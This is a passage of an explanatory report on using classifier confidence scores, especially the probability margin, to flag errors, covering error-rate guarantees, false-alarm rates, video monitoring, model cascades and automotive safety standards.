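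The method works with any confidence score, including the margin, but Geifman and El-Yaniv tested only the top probability and a score based on repeated randomised runs of the network. The guarantee still holds with a worse score, but more errors remain among the confident answers, so the user has to reject more images to meet the same limit.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled images and the images seen in use are drawn independently from the same population. Fog, a new scanner or a retrained network can break this assumption, and the user then needs new labels. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted answers, so the rate for one class or group can be well above the limit.

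In the ShiftGuard experiment, Gogulapati avoids the weak point in the proof by fixing every candidate threshold before looking at the calibration labels. The experiment covers 315 rules (five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes), and the error bounds hold simultaneously for all of them with 95% confidence. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% limit on the error rate, the chosen threshold on the top probability accepted 845 images, of which 15 were errors, giving an observed error rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 4.04%. On 10,000 test images, the same threshold accepted 84.8% with an error rate of 2.06%.

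Much of the gap between the observed error rate of 1.8% and the bound of 4.04% comes from correcting for the 315 rules checked. For a single rule fixed in advance, 15 errors in 845 answers would give a bound of about 2.7%. The correction matters most for small calibration sets, because even a rule with no errors then needs at least 171 accepted images to meet a 5% limit. With 250 labelled images, the top probability met the limit at 70.8% coverage, while a score based on the distance between internal features could not meet it.

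ShiftGuard did not test the margin. It also did not test shifted images, so its bounds apply only to images like those in CIFAR-10.

### How many alarms are real

A low error rate among accepted answers can come with many false alarms. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 objects and gets 200 wrong. A margin threshold flags 140 of the errors along with 490 correct answers, so 22% of the 630 alarms are actual errors. The system accepts the other 9,370 answers, which include 60 errors, so the error rate among accepted answers falls from 2% to 0.64%.

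This threshold flags 70% of errors and 5% of correct answers. The table uses the same two rates for classifiers that make fewer or more errors.

| Errors in 10,000 answers | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 499 | 2.7% | 0.06% |
| 200 | 140 | 490 | 22% | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 450 | 61% | 3.4% |

As a classifier gets more accurate, a smaller share of its alarms point to actual errors, even when the score separates right from wrong answers equally well. People who see 36 false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all.

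Whether the alarms are worth having depends on how long they take to check and how serious the errors they prevent are. If a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, 630 alarms take three and a half hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing 140 wrong diagnoses, but probably too much for 140 wrongly sorted holiday photographs.

### Thirty frames a second

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A monitor that raises an alarm on 1% of them would raise 1,080 alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. No driver could respond to them all, and a car that braked each time would be unusable.

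Raising an alarm only after three low margins in a row removes fewer alarms than it would if frames were independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. With independent frames, three in a row would occur once in a million, or about once every nine hours. Suppose instead that a frame with a low margin has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 1,080 low-margin frames in an hour then come in about 108 runs, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. The rule would still raise about 87 alarms an hour, some 800 times as many as there would be if frames were independent.

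The same dependence weakens guarantees based on video. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames cover only 100 seconds and may show the same few cars throughout. The claim of at most 0.1% error needs 3,000 accepted answers from unrelated scenes.

Waiting for several frames before raising an alarm filters out brief glitches, and a short delay may be harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a case study in which the tracking software drops a stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a collision. A monitor in this case can ignore a single bad frame but must respond well before the fourteenth consecutive miss.

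A classifier's predictions can become steadier while becoming less accurate. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) pair a small network with a large one and pass an image to the large one when the small one's top probability is below 0.7. They tested the pair on 30-frame sequences in which a CIFAR-10 image gradually deteriorates. Accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, but the predicted class changed less often from frame to frame, and the share of images passed to the large network fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%. A warning rule based on changes in the predicted class or on low confidence would therefore have raised fewer warnings as the images got worse.

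### Safety gained and availability lost

Salvi and colleagues mainly study a monitor that doesn't use class probabilities. It learns rules about weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, and uses them to predict whether an object detector will miss something. People can read the rules, which are "fuzzy", meaning that an image can match a rule to some degree.

Three measures describe how well the monitor works. Safety gain is the share of images on which the detector made an error and the monitor warned. Residual hazard is the share with an error and no warning. Availability cost is the share with a warning but no error. In the example of 10,000 objects, safety gain would be 1.4%, residual hazard 0.6% and availability cost 4.9%.

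The table gives the results for the errors that matter most in the case study, missed cars in the vehicle's path.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random warnings | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, so a monitor that never warned would have been equally safe without reducing availability. The neural network caught about 85% of the dangerous misses but also warned on most of the images without one. The table therefore supports the claim in the paper's abstract that the fuzzy monitor kept the system available, but not the claim that it increased safety more than the alternatives.

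These figures are also uncertain. The test used about 2,300 images, so a hazard of 0.5% is only about 11 images. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for every monitor, but the sums in the table range from 0.38% to 0.57%. The study's three measures are more useful than its ranking of the monitors. Anyone testing a margin threshold could report them, though neither this study nor ShiftGuard did so for a margin threshold.

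### Responding to a warning

A person can correct a flagged answer if there is time. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested combinations of uncertainty scores and rules for selecting which outputs to review, though it did not test the margin. When reviewers could check 10% of the output, one combination reduced errors by 43.2% and another by only 14.7%. Most of that difference came from the selection rule. Keeping the weaker score but switching to a rule that concentrated on the riskiest pixels raised the reduction from 14.7% to 38.6%.

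A second sensor can reveal an object that the camera missed and that therefore has no margin. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) compares the obstacles found by a camera with those found by lidar, and checks whether each output is consistent over time. If the camera reports a clear road and lidar reports an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong, and further comparisons can help identify which. In a driving simulator, the monitors gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident in realistic scenarios, and they typically took less than five milliseconds to run. If both sensors failed together, for instance in heavy snow, they would not disagree and the check would not be triggered.

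When nothing else can settle the question in time, the car can slow down, stop, or hand control to a person. Slowing down is the natural fallback because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But each false alarm delays the journey, and braking for no reason can cause a collision. Handing over control works only if the warning comes early enough for the driver to look up and understand the scene.

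### Passing doubtful inputs to a larger model

Among the possible responses to an alarm, passing the input to a larger model has the most evidence involving margins. In *Energy-Efficient Adaptive Machine Learning on IoT End-Nodes With Class-Dependent Confidence*, Daghero, Burrello and colleagues (2020) use the probability margin this way on a small battery-powered processor. Every input goes to a small model first, and the large model runs only if the margin is below a threshold. If the large model uses ten times as much energy as the small one and receives 30% of inputs, the average energy per input is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 times what the small model uses, compared with 10 times for always using the large model.

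On German traffic signs, the pair reached 84.5% accuracy, 0.8 percentage points higher than the large model alone, and used 56% less energy. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.2 points more accurate and used 11% less energy, and on spoken commands it was 1.0 point less accurate and used 64% less. The accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because they were taken from the highest points on curves measured with test data. The experiment shows that the probability margin works for this purpose, but not that it works better than the top probability, because it didn't compare the two.

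Daghero and colleagues set a separate threshold for each predicted class. In one configuration, two easily confused speed-limit signs had thresholds of 0.77 and 0.73, and the small model sent the large model more than half of the inputs it assigned to them. The stop sign had a threshold of 0.43, and only 3% of its inputs went to the large model. When matching the large model's accuracy, separate thresholds used 3% to 26% less energy than a single threshold, but at one lower accuracy on traffic signs they used 7% more. These results are better evidence for separate thresholds than the farmland study by Fumera and colleagues, because Daghero and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data. A separate guarantee for each class would take many more labels. With ten classes, a 5% limit on the error rate and 95% confidence overall, each class would need at least 104 accepted answers without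 an error.

*Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models* (Streeter, 2018) uses the logit margin. On ImageNet, a network with 77% accuracy was right more than 95% of the time on the 44% of images with the widest logit margins. Adding the top probability and entropy to the rule hardly changed the results. Streeter then built sequences of networks that stop at the first sufficiently confident answer.

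| Stage | Multiplications (millions) | Logit margin needed to stop | Share of images answered | Accuracy on those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1.98 | 40% | 88% |
| 2 | 77 | 1.67 | 16% | 73% |
| 3 | 162 | 1.23 | 18% | 62% |
| 4 | 150 | 1.24 | 7% | 45% |
| 5 | 569 | none | 19% | 45% |

The sequence averages about 314 million multiplications per image, compared with 569 million for always using the last, larger network. But that network is right on only 45% of the images that reach it, so a warning system needs to apply a threshold to its answers too.

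*Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2023) includes this second check. One monitor decides whether to trust a small local model or call a large remote one, and another decides whether to trust the remote answer or fall back on something else. In four case studies, halving the remote calls left accuracy barely below the remote model's, and in two of the studies the combination did better than the remote model alone. Weiss and Tonella also cite their earlier study, which found no statistical difference between softmax-based scores in detecting mistakes, and they list the probability margin as one of these scores.

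Other comparisons favour the margin slightly. In *AppealNet* (2021), a margin rule did slightly better than two other simple rules in most cases, but a network trained to decide which inputs to pass on reduced computation by up to a further 36% on traffic signs. *WAVECLIP* (2025), which processes an image in increasingly fine detail until its prediction is confident enough, reports that a margin threshold was more stable across datasets than a threshold on the top probability. The paper uses the same symbol for raw similarity scores and probabilities, so the margin may be the difference between either two scores or two probabilities.

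Passing inputs from a small network to a large one can fail when conditions change. With light noise on CIFAR-10 images, Mitra and colleagues' large network was right 84% of the time and the small one 67%, so passing on the right images could have improved accuracy a lot. But under noise, selection quality fell from 0.69 to as low as 0.35, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. With heavy noise on CIFAR-100, both networks were right less than 10% of the time, and no selection rule could have helped.

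Timing is also a problem. If fog narrows the margins, the large model receives more inputs just when the car needs quick answers. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026) notes that adjusting the threshold does not guarantee that the system will meet a strict time limit on new data, and its method switches whole models on or off instead.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) argues that, for language models, an ordinary threshold also leaves the error rate of the combined system uncontrolled. In its alternative, each model produces a list of possible answers, calibrated to include the right one with a chosen probability, and the length of the list determines whether the input goes to the next model. If each of two models has a 5% chance of leaving out the right answer, the system's final list includes it at least 90% of the time. A user who prefers a margin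 threshold can fix the whole sequence of models and thresholds in advance, count the system's final errors on labelled data, and bound its error rate in the same way as for a single classifier.

### What road-vehicle standards ask for

As Antonante and colleagues summarise them, the main standards do not prescribe a particular confidence score. ISO 26262 deals mostly with electronic systems and covers little about algorithms. ISO 21448 extends to hazards that arise when everything works as designed but conditions are unexpected, and contains general advice on development. UL 4600, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe, but lets the developer choose the technique. Their 2022 summary predates ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO specification on AI safety in road vehicles, published in December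 2024.

Under a standard like UL 4600, a developer could use a margin monitor as one piece of evidence but would have to show how much it reduces the danger. Showing this by road testing alone would be slow. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 answers, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a crash to support a claim of at most one crash in 100 million miles, and Antonante and colleagues note that the test would have to restart after every software update.

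ISO 34503 comes closer to requiring a monitor. It sets out how to describe the conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate, such as road type, weather and time of day. According to Salvi and colleagues, its default form of description requires a monitor that detects when the vehicle leaves those conditions. A threshold on the margin cannot serve as that monitor, because the margin can stay wide on inputs unlike anything in the training data. It would work well alongside one, though, because an error limit calculated from labelled images holds only while the car stays in the conditions those images represent.
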